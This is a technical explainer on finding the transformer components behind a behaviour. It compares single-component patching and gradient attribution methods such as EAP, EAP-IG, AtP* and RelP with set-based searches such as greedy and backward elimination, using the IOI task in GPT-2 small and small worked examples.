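# Finding the components a model needs for a behaviour: scoring units one at a time and searching over sets

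## What does it mean to say that a model needs a component?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word, given the words so far. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain this computation in terms of the network's internal parts. Much of their work starts with localisation, which means choosing one behaviour, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and finding the parts it depends on. The standard method is to switch a part off or replace its output, run the model again and measure how much of the behaviour is lost.

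Removing parts one at a time would show which ones the model needs if every part worked independently. But some parts matter only in combination with others, and some have substitutes, so removing two parts together can do far more or far less damage than the sum of removing each alone. Researchers have developed two families of methods in response. One scores each part separately and keeps the highest scorers, while the other runs the model on whole sets of parts. Comparing them requires care because researchers use "the model needs this part" for several different claims, and one can be true when another is false.

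### Components and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one long vector of numbers for each token, the residual stream. The stream begins as an encoding of the token and its position, and every layer reads it and adds something to it. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens' streams to later ones. An MLP layer (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons that processes each token's stream separately. If x is the stream going into an attention layer, and h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on are the outputs of its heads, the stream coming out is

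x + h₁(x) + h₂(x) + …

After the last layer, the model uses the stream to compute a number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Tokens with higher logits get higher probabilities.

This sum makes it easy to delete a single head's term from a transformer without changing the other terms in that layer. But later layers compute nonlinear functions of the whole stream, so the deletion changes their outputs, and the measured effect includes all of these changes.

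A component is any internal unit that a researcher can intervene on separately. For example, *MechRL* (2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-2 small as a graph of 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers, joined by edges that carry one unit's output to another's input. Researchers choose how large these units are, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) surveys studies that intervene on anything from single neurons to whole layers. A circuit is a subset of components, with their connections, that is proposed to carry out a behaviour.

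### The usual test case

Many of the arguments about these methods go back to one task in GPT-2 small, indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, gave the model unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". Their main measure was the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. Anything that raises both logits equally, such as detecting that a name should come next, cancels out.

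Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits by hand and arrived at a circuit of 26 of the 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others use that signal to steer attention away from "John", and a group called name movers copies the remaining name to the output. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, regard this circuit as the closest thing to a known right answer in any realistic language model, and note that researchers test localisation methods on it more often than on any other. The circuit is still only an approximation, and Wang and colleagues reported that it failed the hardest of their tests.

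### Taking a component out

The crudest way to remove a component is zero ablation, which sets its output to zero. But zero is an arbitrary value, and later layers may depend on a head's average output as if it were a constant. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with zero ablation, so they used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a reference set of prompts. This removes the information that varies between those prompts and keeps what they share. Their reference set used counterfactual prompts with the same sentence templates but three unrelated names, so that no name occurs twice and no answer is right.

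Activation patching uses a more specific replacement, the value that the component takes on one particular counterfactual prompt. It has two directions, noising and denoising, and Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) warn in *How to use and interpret activation patching* against treating them as symmetric. In noising, the researcher stores the model's internal outputs on the counterfactual prompt, then runs the model on the clean prompt while overwriting one component's output with its stored value. The noising effect is the resulting drop in logit difference. In denoising, the researcher runs the model on the counterfactual prompt with one component's output replaced by its value from the clean prompt. The denoising effect is how much of the logit difference this restores.

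A component that restores the answer under denoising may not be the only one the model needs. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" forward and a later neuron that combines the two words. Pasting in the neuron's clean value is enough to restore the answer because that value already contains the head's contribution, but the model still needs the head to compute that value in the first place.

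Every patching result also depends on the contrast between the two prompts, so a component is necessary for a behaviour only relative to a particular counterfactual. Patching between a sentence about Angela Merkel and the same sentence about Joe Biden will find components that handle the person, but will miss any that establish that the answer is a country. On IOI, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that when the counterfactual had three unrelated names, L5H5, one of the circuit's four induction heads (heads that recognise repeated text), had the second-largest noising effect of all 144 heads. When the counterfactual only swapped the two names, all four induction heads fell out of the top 26. The swapped sentence still repeats a name, so patching changes little in the heads that detect repetition.

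### The behaviour lost when a whole set goes

Call the pool of candidate components M, and let m(K) be the average logit difference when only the components in K run normally and everything else in M has its output replaced. Then m(M) is the intact model. For any set S of components, define

f(S) = m(M) − m(M ∖ S)

where M ∖ S means everything in M except S. This is the behaviour lost when all of S goes at once, and for a single component i, with patching as the replacement, f({i}) is simply its noising effect. The measure can vary. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) uses the same quantity under the name joint ablation loss, with the log-probability of the correct answer in place of the logit difference and with zeros as the replacement.

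f need not grow as the set grows. In GPT-2 small, Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that patching the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, and patching the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered it by 1.44. Patching all 144 together lowered it by only 3.68, less than patching the circuit alone. The interaction, meaning the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects, is about −2.5. The outside heads favour the right name while the circuit is intact but push towards the wrong one once it is patched, so patching them as well restores 1.08 of the lost logit difference.

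With f in hand, the selection problem has two common forms. One fixes the size of the set and looks for the most damage:

maximise f(S) with |S| ≤ k

where |S| is the number of components in S. The other fixes a target τ for the damage and looks for the smallest set that reaches it:

minimise |S| with f(S) ≥ τ

The "at most" in the first form matters when f can fall as the set grows, because the best set may then have fewer than k members. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* that choosing k elements out of n in this way is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently. Trying every subset is not feasible either, since 144 heads have 2¹⁴⁴ subsets. Researchers who want a circuit that works by itself often look instead for a small S such that f(M ∖ S), the loss from removing everything else,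 stays near zero.

### Four claims that sound alike

Someone who writes that a model "needs" certain heads could mean any of the following.

- A component i is necessary alone: f({i}) is large, so the behaviour goes when that one component goes and everything else stays.
- A set S is jointly necessary: f(S) is large, but f(S ∖ {i}) is small for every member i. Removing all of S destroys the behaviour, and leaving any one member in place saves it.
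- A set S is sufficient: f(M ∖ S) is small, so the behaviour survives on S with the rest of the pool removed.
- A set S is minimal for one of these properties: no smaller part of S has the property too.

Wang and colleagues found an early example of the gap between single and joint removal in the MLP layers of GPT-2 small. The model still performed well on IOI when they knocked out any one MLP layer except the first, but it could not do the task when they knocked out all the MLP layers after the first. Testing those eleven layers one at a time would therefore have suggested that the model needs none of them, although it needs them as a group. This result does not establish joint necessity in the sense above, which would also require showing that restoring any single layer rescues the task.

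Minimality needs its own test because a set can have the other properties without explaining anything. The full model, as *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes, is both necessary and sufficient for everything it does. There are also degrees of minimality. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) calls a circuit locally minimal if removing any single element breaks it, and shows that this can mislead, because removing several elements at once may leave the circuit valid. Removing any group of elements breaks a subset-minimal circuit, and a cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest valid one anywhere in the model. Joint necessity as defined here is also a local property. It concerns only what happens when one member stays, and since f can go down as well as up, a smaller group inside S might still destroy the behaviour by itself. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, researchers typically test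 that a circuit is sufficient and do not claim that it is the smallest.

### Keeping a set and removing it

Two numbers recur in the evaluation of circuits. Faithfulness is how much of the behaviour survives when everything outside the set goes. In the version that Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, adopted for their benchmark of interpretability methods, it is

faithfulness(S) = (m(S) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)) = 1 − f(M ∖ S) / f(M)

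where m(∅) is the score with every component in the pool replaced. A value of 0 means that the set recovers nothing and 1 that it matches the full model. The removal effect turns the experiment round and takes out the set itself. On the same scale,

removal effect(S) = f(S) / f(M)

The second quantity has several names. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) measure it as completeness in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. Wang and colleagues had used that word for a stricter requirement, that the circuit and the full model still behave alike whichever part of the circuit one knocks out of both.

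Under these formulas, the patching figures for the 26 IOI heads give a faithfulness of 0.61 and a removal effect of 1.29. Wang and colleagues, using mean ablation, reported that their circuit keeps 87% of the model's performance. The normalisation explains little of the gap between 0.61 and 87%. Much of it probably comes from the choice of replacement values, so a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without knowing the ablation method.

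Some studies now report both numbers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) gives a circuit for grammatical agreement, made of 18 neurons and one attention head, as 78% necessary and 83% sufficient. Those two figures happen to lie close together, and elsewhere they do not. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked edges by individual importance in four models and patched the top 20 out of the full model. Faithfulness fell below 0.1 in every model, although the circuits that could carry the behaviour by themselves were often large. Twenty edges were enough to break the behaviour and far from enough to produce it. (Whether all twenty were needed for the damage is a further question, which a cumulative test of this kind leaves open.)

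The smallest example that shows why neither number implies the other is a model with two components, A and B. The behaviour scores 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. It requires both components in the AND case and only one, either A or B, in the OR case.

| | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|
| f({A}), and likewise f({B}) | 1 | 0 |
| f({A, B}) | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction of A and B | −1 | +1 |
| Faithfulness of {A} | 0 | 1 |
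| Removal effect of {A} | 1 | 0 |

When a behaviour needs both A and B (AND), each is necessary, but neither can produce the behaviour alone. When either A or B is enough (OR), removing one has no effect because the other still produces the behaviour. Removing both breaks it, so the two are jointly necessary even though neither is necessary alone. Noising one component at a time therefore finds both components of an AND and neither component of an OR, while denoising one at a time does the opposite. Both patterns occur in real transformers, AND where a later head depends on an earlier one, and OR where a backup head takes over from a removed head.

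Chen and colleagues combine the two cases in a toy circuit whose output adds the result of A₁ AND A₂ to the result of A₃ OR A₄. The smallest set with full faithfulness is A₁, A₂ and either one of the OR inputs. The smallest set with the full removal effect is A₃, A₄ and either one of the AND inputs. These two sets always differ, so a method that optimises one measure while keeping the set small will tend to discard components that the other depends on.

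### Ranking components or testing sets

There are broadly two ways to look for a good S. The one that takes less computation is to calculate f({i}) for every component and keep the k with the highest values, without ever testing those k together. The other is to evaluate f on larger sets and use the results to guide the choice. Vig and colleagues used both in 2020 to study the attention heads behind gender bias in GPT-2. Their TOP-K method kept the heads with the strongest individual effects, while GREEDY added, at each step, the head that contributed most to the joint effect of those already chosen. In the OR case, a ranking can't distinguish A and B from components that do nothing, because both score zero. Evaluating f({A, B}) would show that they matter, but only if the search tries that pair.

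## How are components scored one at a time?

The most direct score for a component is its own noising effect, f({i}), which researchers measure by patching that component and nothing else. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define it as an average over many pairs of clean and counterfactual prompts. Let aᵢ and aᵢ′ be the outputs of component i on the clean and the counterfactual prompt of a pair. Writing m(aᵢ) for the metric on the clean run (usually the logit difference) and m(aᵢ′) for the metric after aᵢ′ replaces aᵢ, the score is

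f({i}) = average over pairs of [m(aᵢ) − m(aᵢ′)]

Vig and colleagues used causal mediation analysis, in which this score is an indirect effect. The prompt is the cause, the answer is the outcome, and the score is the part of the change in the answer that passes through component i.

Averaging effects over prompts can make an important component look unimportant. If patching a head lowers the output by one logit on half of the prompts and raises it by one on the other half, its average effect is zero, although it matters on every prompt. Averaging the absolute values gives 1 instead. A component that responds to only one name also gets a low average, and Kramár and colleagues found a few of these in IOI.

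Exact patching takes a lot of compute because it needs a separate run for every component on every pair. This is manageable for the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small, but the same model has 32,491 edges. DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B has about 2.7 billion neurons to test on a 1,024-token prompt, counting each neuron once per token.

### Estimating every effect from one gradient

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed replacing all those runs with a linear approximation. The gradient ∇m(aᵢ) is a list of slopes, one for each number in the component's output, and each slope gives how fast the metric changes as that number changes. A first-order Taylor expansion around the clean output uses these slopes to predict the metric after the swap:

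m(aᵢ′) ≈ m(aᵢ) + (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) · ∇m(aᵢ)

Rearranging gives an estimate of the loss:

m(aᵢ) − m(aᵢ′) ≈ (aᵢ − aᵢ′) · ∇m(aᵢ)

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products. Suppose a head's output is (1, 0) on the clean prompt and (0.5, 1) on the counterfactual, and the slopes are 2 and 0.3. The estimated loss is then 0.5 × 2 + (−1) × 0.3 = 0.7.

Backpropagation, the algorithm used in training, computes the gradient for every activation in one backward pass. Two forward passes supply the clean and counterfactual outputs, so three passes per prompt pair are enough to score every component in the model.

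Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies the same idea to connections. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2024), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, first circulated it in 2023. An edge from unit u to unit v carries u's output into v's input, and since v's input is a sum of earlier outputs, one can imagine swapping u's term for v alone. If zᵤ and zᵤ′ are u's clean and counterfactual outputs, the score is

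score(u → v) = (zᵤ − zᵤ′) · ∇ᵥm

where ∇ᵥm is the gradient with respect to v's input. All edges out of u share the same difference and all edges into v share the same gradient, so three passes still suffice. Researchers who want scores for whole units can add up the edge scores. *Beyond Patching* (2026) adds the absolute scores of all edges that touch a unit, which stops edges of opposite sign from cancelling.

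The estimates can be far from the exact effects. Syed and colleagues compared the two on a small model that completes Python documentation, and the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in exact effects (R² = 0.27). The fitted line had a slope of 0.53, so an edge's exact effect was typically about half its estimate. EAP still recovered hand-made circuits well, which suggests that a rough ordering can be useful even when the estimated sizes are wrong.

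### When the slope at one point misleads

A gradient describes the metric only very close to the clean run, so attribution patching can miss a component whose effect has levelled off, which is called the saturation failure. Suppose the metric is min(a, 1), where a is a single activation, so it rises with a up to 1 and is flat after that. Let a be 3 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. Patching lowers the metric from 1 to 0, a true loss of 1. But the gradient at a = 3 is 0, so attribution patching estimates a loss of 3 × 0 = 0. The component gets the same score as one that does nothing, even though patching it removes the whole behaviour.

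Taking the slope at the counterfactual end would give the opposite error, an estimate of 3 × 1 = 3. Integrated gradients, an older technique for attributing a network's output to its inputs, averages the slope along the path between the two ends. Here the slope is 1 when a is between 0 and 1, and 0 when a is between 1 and 3. The average is therefore 1/3, and the estimate is 3 × 1/3 = 1, which is the true loss.

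| Slope used for min(a, 1) | Value | Estimated loss (true loss: 1) |
|---|---|---|
| At the clean end, a = 3 | 0 | 0 |
| At the counterfactual end, a = 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Mean of the two ends | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of five steps (0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4, 3) | 1/5 | 0.6 |
| Mean over the whole path | 1/3 | 1 |

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, added this idea to EAP to make EAP-IG. They blend the token embeddings (the vectors that encode the input tokens) of the two prompts in several proportions, run the model forward and backward on each blend, and average the gradients. An edge's score is zᵤ − zᵤ′ multiplied by that average. They used five steps, and found that as few as three gave similar circuits. On five of their six tasks, averaging just the gradients at the two unblended prompts did about as well as EAP-IG, so much of the benefit seems to come from taking a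 gradient anywhere other than the clean prompt.

EAP-IG also makes it possible to use KL divergence as the metric. KL divergence measures how far the patched model's whole output distribution is from the intact model's, so it doesn't require choosing a right and a wrong answer. Its minimum is 0, reached when nothing has changed, so its gradient on the clean run is always 0 and plain EAP scores every edge at zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem by using gradients from blended prompts, which are not zero.

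EAP-IG can still differ from exact patching because its path runs through the input, so every component moves at once, and a component may move unevenly. In the example, suppose that a equals 3t² when the input has gone a fraction t of the way from counterfactual to clean. Then a stays below 1 for the first 58% of the path, the average slope is 0.58, and the estimate is 1.73. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, correct this by weighting each gradient by how far the activation moves during that step. The resulting score, called conductance, is 1 again. They prove that when a function is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches in the same order as exact patching, while the average that EAP-IG uses may not.

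Moving one activation along a straight line while keeping the rest of the clean run fixed would recover that activation's exact effect, given enough steps. But this requires a separate series of passes for each component, which loses most of the reduction in compute.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG's scores with those from exact patching. The linear correlation was above 0.8 on all six tasks and always higher than EAP's. But EAP's ranking of the full list of edges was closer to exact patching's, and EAP-IG's ranking was closer only among roughly the top 50 edges. Those top edges determine what a small circuit contains, and EAP-IG's circuits were at least as faithful as EAP's.

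Both methods are still in regular use. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, includes them among its stable algorithms, and Wu and colleagues treat EAP-IG as the state of the art to improve on.

### Attention and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues found two reasons why attribution patching misses some important components. Their corrected method, AtP\*, has a separate fix for each.

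One cause is saturation inside attention. A head compares a query vector from the current token with a key vector from each earlier token, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 6, which puts 99.8% of the weight on one of them. If patching the query changes the difference to −6, nearly all the weight moves to the other token. But the slope of the weight at a difference of 6 is only about 0.0025, so the linear estimate of the change in weight is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, while the real change is 0.995. AtP\* recomputes the attention weights exactly with the patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For all queries and keys together, this takes less computation than two extra forward passes.

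The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. A component affects the output directly, through the residual stream, and indirectly, through later layers that respond to it. If the direct effect is 5 and the indirect effect is −4.5, the total is 0.5. A 10% error in the indirect effect, making it −4.95, reduces the estimate to 0.05, and the component drops far down the ranking. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once per layer, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time, and averages the absolute estimates. Blocking the layer responsible for the indirect effect removes the cancellation. This helps most on single prompt pairs, because accidental cancellations differ between prompts and matter less when estimates are averaged over many pairs.

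Neither repair guarantees a complete list. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates as a filter, then patching the highest-scoring components exactly. Exact patching removes components with inflated scores but can't recover those the filter missed, which is why they concentrated on underestimates.

### Replacing the gradient

Averaging gradients and recomputing attention both keep the ordinary gradient for most of the network. In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) introduced relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient throughout with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a method that passes the output back through the layers and divides it among their inputs. They argue that gradients in deep, strongly nonlinear networks are too noisy to trust.

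In practice, RelP mostly treats parts of the computation as constants. For example, the activation function GELU multiplies its input x by a factor Φ(x) between 0 and 1. Its true slope is Φ(x) plus x times the slope of Φ, but RelP holds the factor fixed and so uses only Φ(x) as the slope. It also holds the attention weights and the divisor in each normalisation layer fixed. Where two activations multiply each other, it halves the gradient.

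The same method works on min(a, 1) when the counterfactual value is 0. At a = 3 the function multiplies its input by 1/3, and holding that factor fixed gives a slope of 1/3 and an estimated loss of 1, which is correct. If the counterfactual value were 0.5, the true loss would be 0.5 but the estimate would be 2.5 × 1/3 = 0.83. Holding attention weights fixed can also make scores inaccurate, because a component then gets no credit for changing where a later head attends, which is how some heads in the IOI circuit work.

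Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. Its largest gains over attribution patching were for whole MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods use two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues had already warned that gradient estimates may be worse for large components, because patching a whole layer is a larger and less linear change than patching a neuron.

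Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, then applied RelP to single neurons in Llama 3.1 8B on a subject-verb agreement task. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the behaviour, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. RelP needed one backward pass, compared with ten for integrated gradients, and usually found smaller circuits at the same faithfulness.

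### Measuring the error itself

Some recent work leaves attribution patching as it is and estimates how wrong it is. The next term in the Taylor expansion is

½ δᵀHδ

where δ is the change in the activation and H, the Hessian, is a table of second derivatives that describes how the slopes themselves change. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compute this term with one extra backward pass and add it to the estimate. They found that most of the error comes from the response of the network downstream, and that the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function predicts almost none of it (a correlation of 0.04).

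Their clearest case is head L4H11 in GPT-2 small, which helps to detect repeated names in IOI. It ranks 7th by exact patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moves it up to 12th. But a single correction can overshoot when the patch is large. On IOI in Pythia-410M, it raised the average error on the five most important components from 22% to 47% of the range of true effects. Splitting the patch into five smaller steps lowered the error to 18%. A single correction also would not help with min(a, 1), because at a = 3 the curvature is zero as well as the slope.

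In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) use a statistical correction that takes less compute. On a given prompt, the errors in many components' estimates tend to have the same sign, so they patch a small sample of components exactly, take the median error and add it to every estimate they have not checked. At equal running time, this lowered the average error in Gemma-2-9B by 17% to 26% compared with using all of that time to measure the highest-scoring components exactly.

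### From scores to a set

Once every component has a score, the researcher has to decide which to keep. Top-k selection keeps the k highest-scoring components. Thresholding keeps every component that scores above some value λ, so the number kept depends on the task and on the units of the metric. Both methods select from the top of the same ranked list, and many papers report results for a range of set sizes instead of choosing one.

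The sign of the score matters more. A component with a positive score supports the behaviour, and one with a negative score works against it. The negative name movers in the IOI circuit, for example, lower the logit of the correct name. Suppose the effects of four components are additive, with values of 1, −0.9, 0.8 and 0.8 and a total of 1.7. If we keep k = 2 components, ranking by signed score selects 1 and 0.8, for a faithfulness of 1.8/1.7 = 1.06. Ranking by absolute score selects 1 and −0.9, for a faithfulness of 0.1/1.7 = 0.06. With k = 3, ranking by signed score overshoots to 1.53, while ranking by absolute score gives 0.53.

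The right ranking depends on the purpose. Hanna and colleagues rank by absolute score because components that suppress a behaviour are part of how the model produces it, even though a signed ranking would give a better-performing circuit. Mueller and colleagues have a measure for each aim. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and rewards circuits that perform well. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, and rewards circuits that behave like the full model. Their benchmark ranks by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. The 2025 paper *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* objects to the absolute ranking because a method that correctly identifies strong negative components will add them to the circuit early, which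 lowers faithfulness and worsens the method's CMD. This happens at k = 2 in the example.

Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, tried a compromise: reserve a fixed share of places for the components with the highest positive scores, then fill the rest by absolute score. This improved CMD in several cases, but the best share differed between models and tasks.

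A circuit made of edges must also connect the input to the output. An edge whose starting unit receives nothing from the rest of the circuit carries only counterfactual information, so researchers prune it. Pruning can remove every edge chosen by a plain top-k selection. Hanna and colleagues found that on subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits of 100 and 200 edges had nothing left after pruning. They instead start from the logits and repeatedly add the edge with the highest absolute score among those that lead into a unit already in the circuit. They call this procedure greedy, but it uses scores fixed in advance and never runs the model on the growing set, so it does not measure joint effects.

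Nikankin and colleagues replaced that procedure with integer linear programming, which finds the connected set of at most k edges with the highest total score. It was much better at maximising the total, but the circuits were hardly more faithful. The researchers attribute this to inaccurate scores. Another possible reason is that the total score is the wrong target, even with exact scores.

### Two separate errors

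Suppose that a researcher predicts the joint effect of a set S by adding up the estimated scores ŝᵢ of its members. The prediction error splits into two parts:

f(S) − Σ ŝᵢ = Σ [f({i}) − ŝᵢ] + [f(S) − Σ f({i})]

The sum of the differences f({i}) − ŝᵢ is the estimation error, which is zero when every individual effect is estimated exactly. The last bracket is the interaction, which depends on the model and on S but not on how the scores are computed, so a better estimate of f({i}) reduces only the estimation error. Zhang and Wang note that patching components jointly adds terms for every pair. Their correction omits these terms because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of components. Zhang and colleagues also caution that accurate individual effects do not imply a faithful circuit.

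The metric min(a + b, 1), with a and b both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, is another example of the OR case. Patching either component alone leaves the metric at 1, so each gets a score of 0 even with perfect measurement, although patching both lowers the metric by 1.

EAP-IG gives a different result here because its path lowers a and b together. The slope is 1 for half of the path, so each component scores 1/2. RelP's fixed factor also gives 1/2 to each. These scores divide the joint effect between the two components, so the researcher at least notices both. But they no longer estimate the effect of removing one component, and a component that contributed 1/2 on its own would get the same score.

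This may help to explain an odd result in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. On a task where GPT-2 small names a word's category, EAP-IG with KL divergence found a fully faithful circuit of 2,000 edges. Hanna and colleagues also built circuits from exact patching scores, which have no estimation error, but none did as well. On IOI, however, when the metric was the logit difference, the exact scores gave circuits with a faithfulness above 0.8, while EAP and EAP-IG levelled off at about 0.6. So estimation error can make circuits much less faithful on some tasks, but removing it does not guarantee the best set.

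### The case for scoring separately

The best argument for these methods is that when effects add up, sorting the scores solves a problem that is NP-hard in general. If f(S) equals the sum of f({i}) over the components i in S, for every set S, then replacing any member of the top k with a lower-scoring component reduces the total. The k components with the highest positive scores therefore maximise f(S) among sets of size k, and adding components from the highest score down until the total reaches a target τ gives the smallest set that reaches it.

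One backward pass also scores every component, including heads that no one had reason to suspect, whereas a search may never try a given head. The calculation involves no random starting point or training run, so another researcher using the same model, prompts and metric can reproduce the scores, though a new sample of prompts can still change them. The scores also rank all the components, so someone who wants 50 instead of 20 can read further down the list and patch the doubtful ones near the cutoff to measure their effects exactly.

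## How does a step-by-step search choose a set?

Statisticians faced the choice between scoring items one at a time and testing them in sets long before interpretability researchers did. Their items were features, which are the columns in a table of data, such as a patient's age, weight and blood pressure. Guyon and Elisseeff (2003), in *An Introduction to Variable and Feature Selection*, give three reasons to use only some of the features: more accurate predictions, faster and cheaper predictors, and a better understanding of the process behind the data. Interpretability researchers mostly care about understanding, but they have borrowed many of the same search methods.

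### Filters and wrappers

Kohavi and John (1997), in *Wrappers for feature subset selection*, distinguish filters from wrappers. A filter chooses features from the data before any classifier uses them, for example by checking how well each one predicts the label. A wrapper treats the learning algorithm as a black box. It trains a classifier on each candidate set it tries, measures the classifier's accuracy on held-out data, and keeps the set with the highest accuracy. Kohavi and John object to filters mainly because they ignore how the chosen set affects the classifier.

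One of Kohavi and John's examples has five binary features. The label is 1 when exactly one of X₁ and X₂ is 1. X₄ is always the opposite of X₂, and X₅ of X₃. No single feature carries any information about the label, so a filter that tests them one at a time scores all five at zero. But the best classifier needs X₁ and either X₂ or X₄. Kohavi and John call X₁ strongly relevant, because removing it alone lowers accuracy. They call X₂ and X₄ weakly relevant, because each helps only when the other is missing.

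Noising a single component in an intact model tests for strong relevance. It would find a component like X₁ but miss components like X₂ and X₄, which can replace each other as in the OR case.

Top-k selection resembles a filter because it chooses components without considering their joint effect. The resemblance is loose, because patching scores come from running the model and some filters do examine whole sets. For example, the FOCUS algorithm tries every subset of features and picks the smallest one that determines the label in the training data. Kohavi and John point out that if medical records include a social security number, FOCUS will pick that number alone, although it is useless for diagnosing new patients. The 2007 survey *A review of feature selection techniques in bioinformatics* also lists several filters that account for dependencies between features.

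For model components, a wrapper tests whole candidate sets by running the model with each set either removed or kept. This takes less work per candidate than Kohavi and John's wrappers because the model is already trained and each test needs only forward passes.

### What "greedy" means

Many wrappers are greedy, but interpretability papers use this word for three different procedures:

- Keeping the components with the highest individual scores. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, describe taking the top-scoring edges as selecting them "greedily", although this is ordinary top-k selection.
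- Growing a connected circuit from fixed scores, as Hanna and colleagues do.
- Measuring the joint effect again at every step. The researcher runs the model on the current set with each possible addition or removal, and uses the results to choose the next change.

Only re-measuring is a search over sets, because only there can choosing one component change the value of another.

### Adding one component at a time

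Forward greedy selection builds a set from nothing:

1. Start with an empty set S.
2. For every component i outside S, run the model with S and i patched together, and compute the gain f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S).
3. Add the component with the largest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until S has k members or f(S) reaches the target.

Vig and colleagues used this method on attention heads with prompts like "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". If the continuation is "was caring", "she" refers to the nurse, which fits the stereotype. If it is "was screaming", "she" refers to the farmer. Changing "she" to "he" reverses which continuation is stereotypical. They recorded each head's attention weights on the "he" prompt and inserted them into the run on the "she" prompt. They measured the effect of a set of heads as the proportional change in the ratio of the two continuations' probabilities.

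To choose k of n components, the search tests n sets at the first step, n − 1 at the second, and so on, for a total of kn − k(k − 1)/2. Choosing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads this way takes 1,395 tests, whereas testing every possible set of 10 would take about 770 trillion. The step-by-step search was still too slow for individual neurons, so Vig and colleagues used TOP-K for those.

The first component chosen is always the one at the top of the individual ranking (if the ranking uses exact effects). The methods can differ from the second choice onwards. Suppose that removing components A, B and C has these effects:

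| Components removed | Behaviour lost |
|---|---|
| A | 5 |
| B | 4.9 |
| C | 3 |
| A and B | 5 |
| A and C | 8 |

Top-2 selection picks A and B. Their individual effects add up to 9.9, but removing both has an effect of only 5. Greedy search also starts with A, then tests how much each remaining component would add to the effect. B adds 5 − 5 = 0 and C adds 8 − 5 = 3, so the search picks C. Removing A and C together has an effect of 8.

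A and B might be two heads in a chain, where B finds some information and A copies it to the output. Removing either head has nearly the same effect, as in the AND case, so ranking them individually counts that effect twice. Greedy search avoids this because it measures B's effect after A has been removed.

Greedy search never removes a component it has added, even if a later addition makes that component redundant. Kohavi and John found it inferior to best-first search, which keeps a record of the sets it has tested and continues from the most promising one. Best-first search can therefore abandon a bad series of choices. Greedy search can also miss backups, because two components that can replace each other both have a gain of zero at first.

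Adding a component can also lower f. Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduced the joint effect, so a search that has to fill all k places may add some of them. A simple solution is to record the set after every step and keep the best one. Algorithms that make some choices at random have stronger theoretical guarantees for objectives of this kind, but Vig and colleagues preferred the deterministic version because it was easier to interpret.

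### Starting from the whole model

The best pair to remove may be a poor pair to keep. Suppose A, B and C are the only components. Removing all three loses 8, and removing B and C, which leaves only A, loses 7.9. Keeping A and C means removing B, which loses 4.9, so the pair's faithfulness is 1 − 4.9/8 = 0.39. Keeping A and B means removing C, which loses only 3, so that pair's faithfulness is 0.63. If B supplies the information that A copies, A needs B to be present.

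A forward search aimed at maximising faithfulness still misses the pair A and B. By itself, C has a faithfulness of 0.38, while A and B have almost none, so the search picks C and then A, and finishes at 0.39. Backward elimination starts with all three and removes C, because losing it does the least damage, which leaves A and B.

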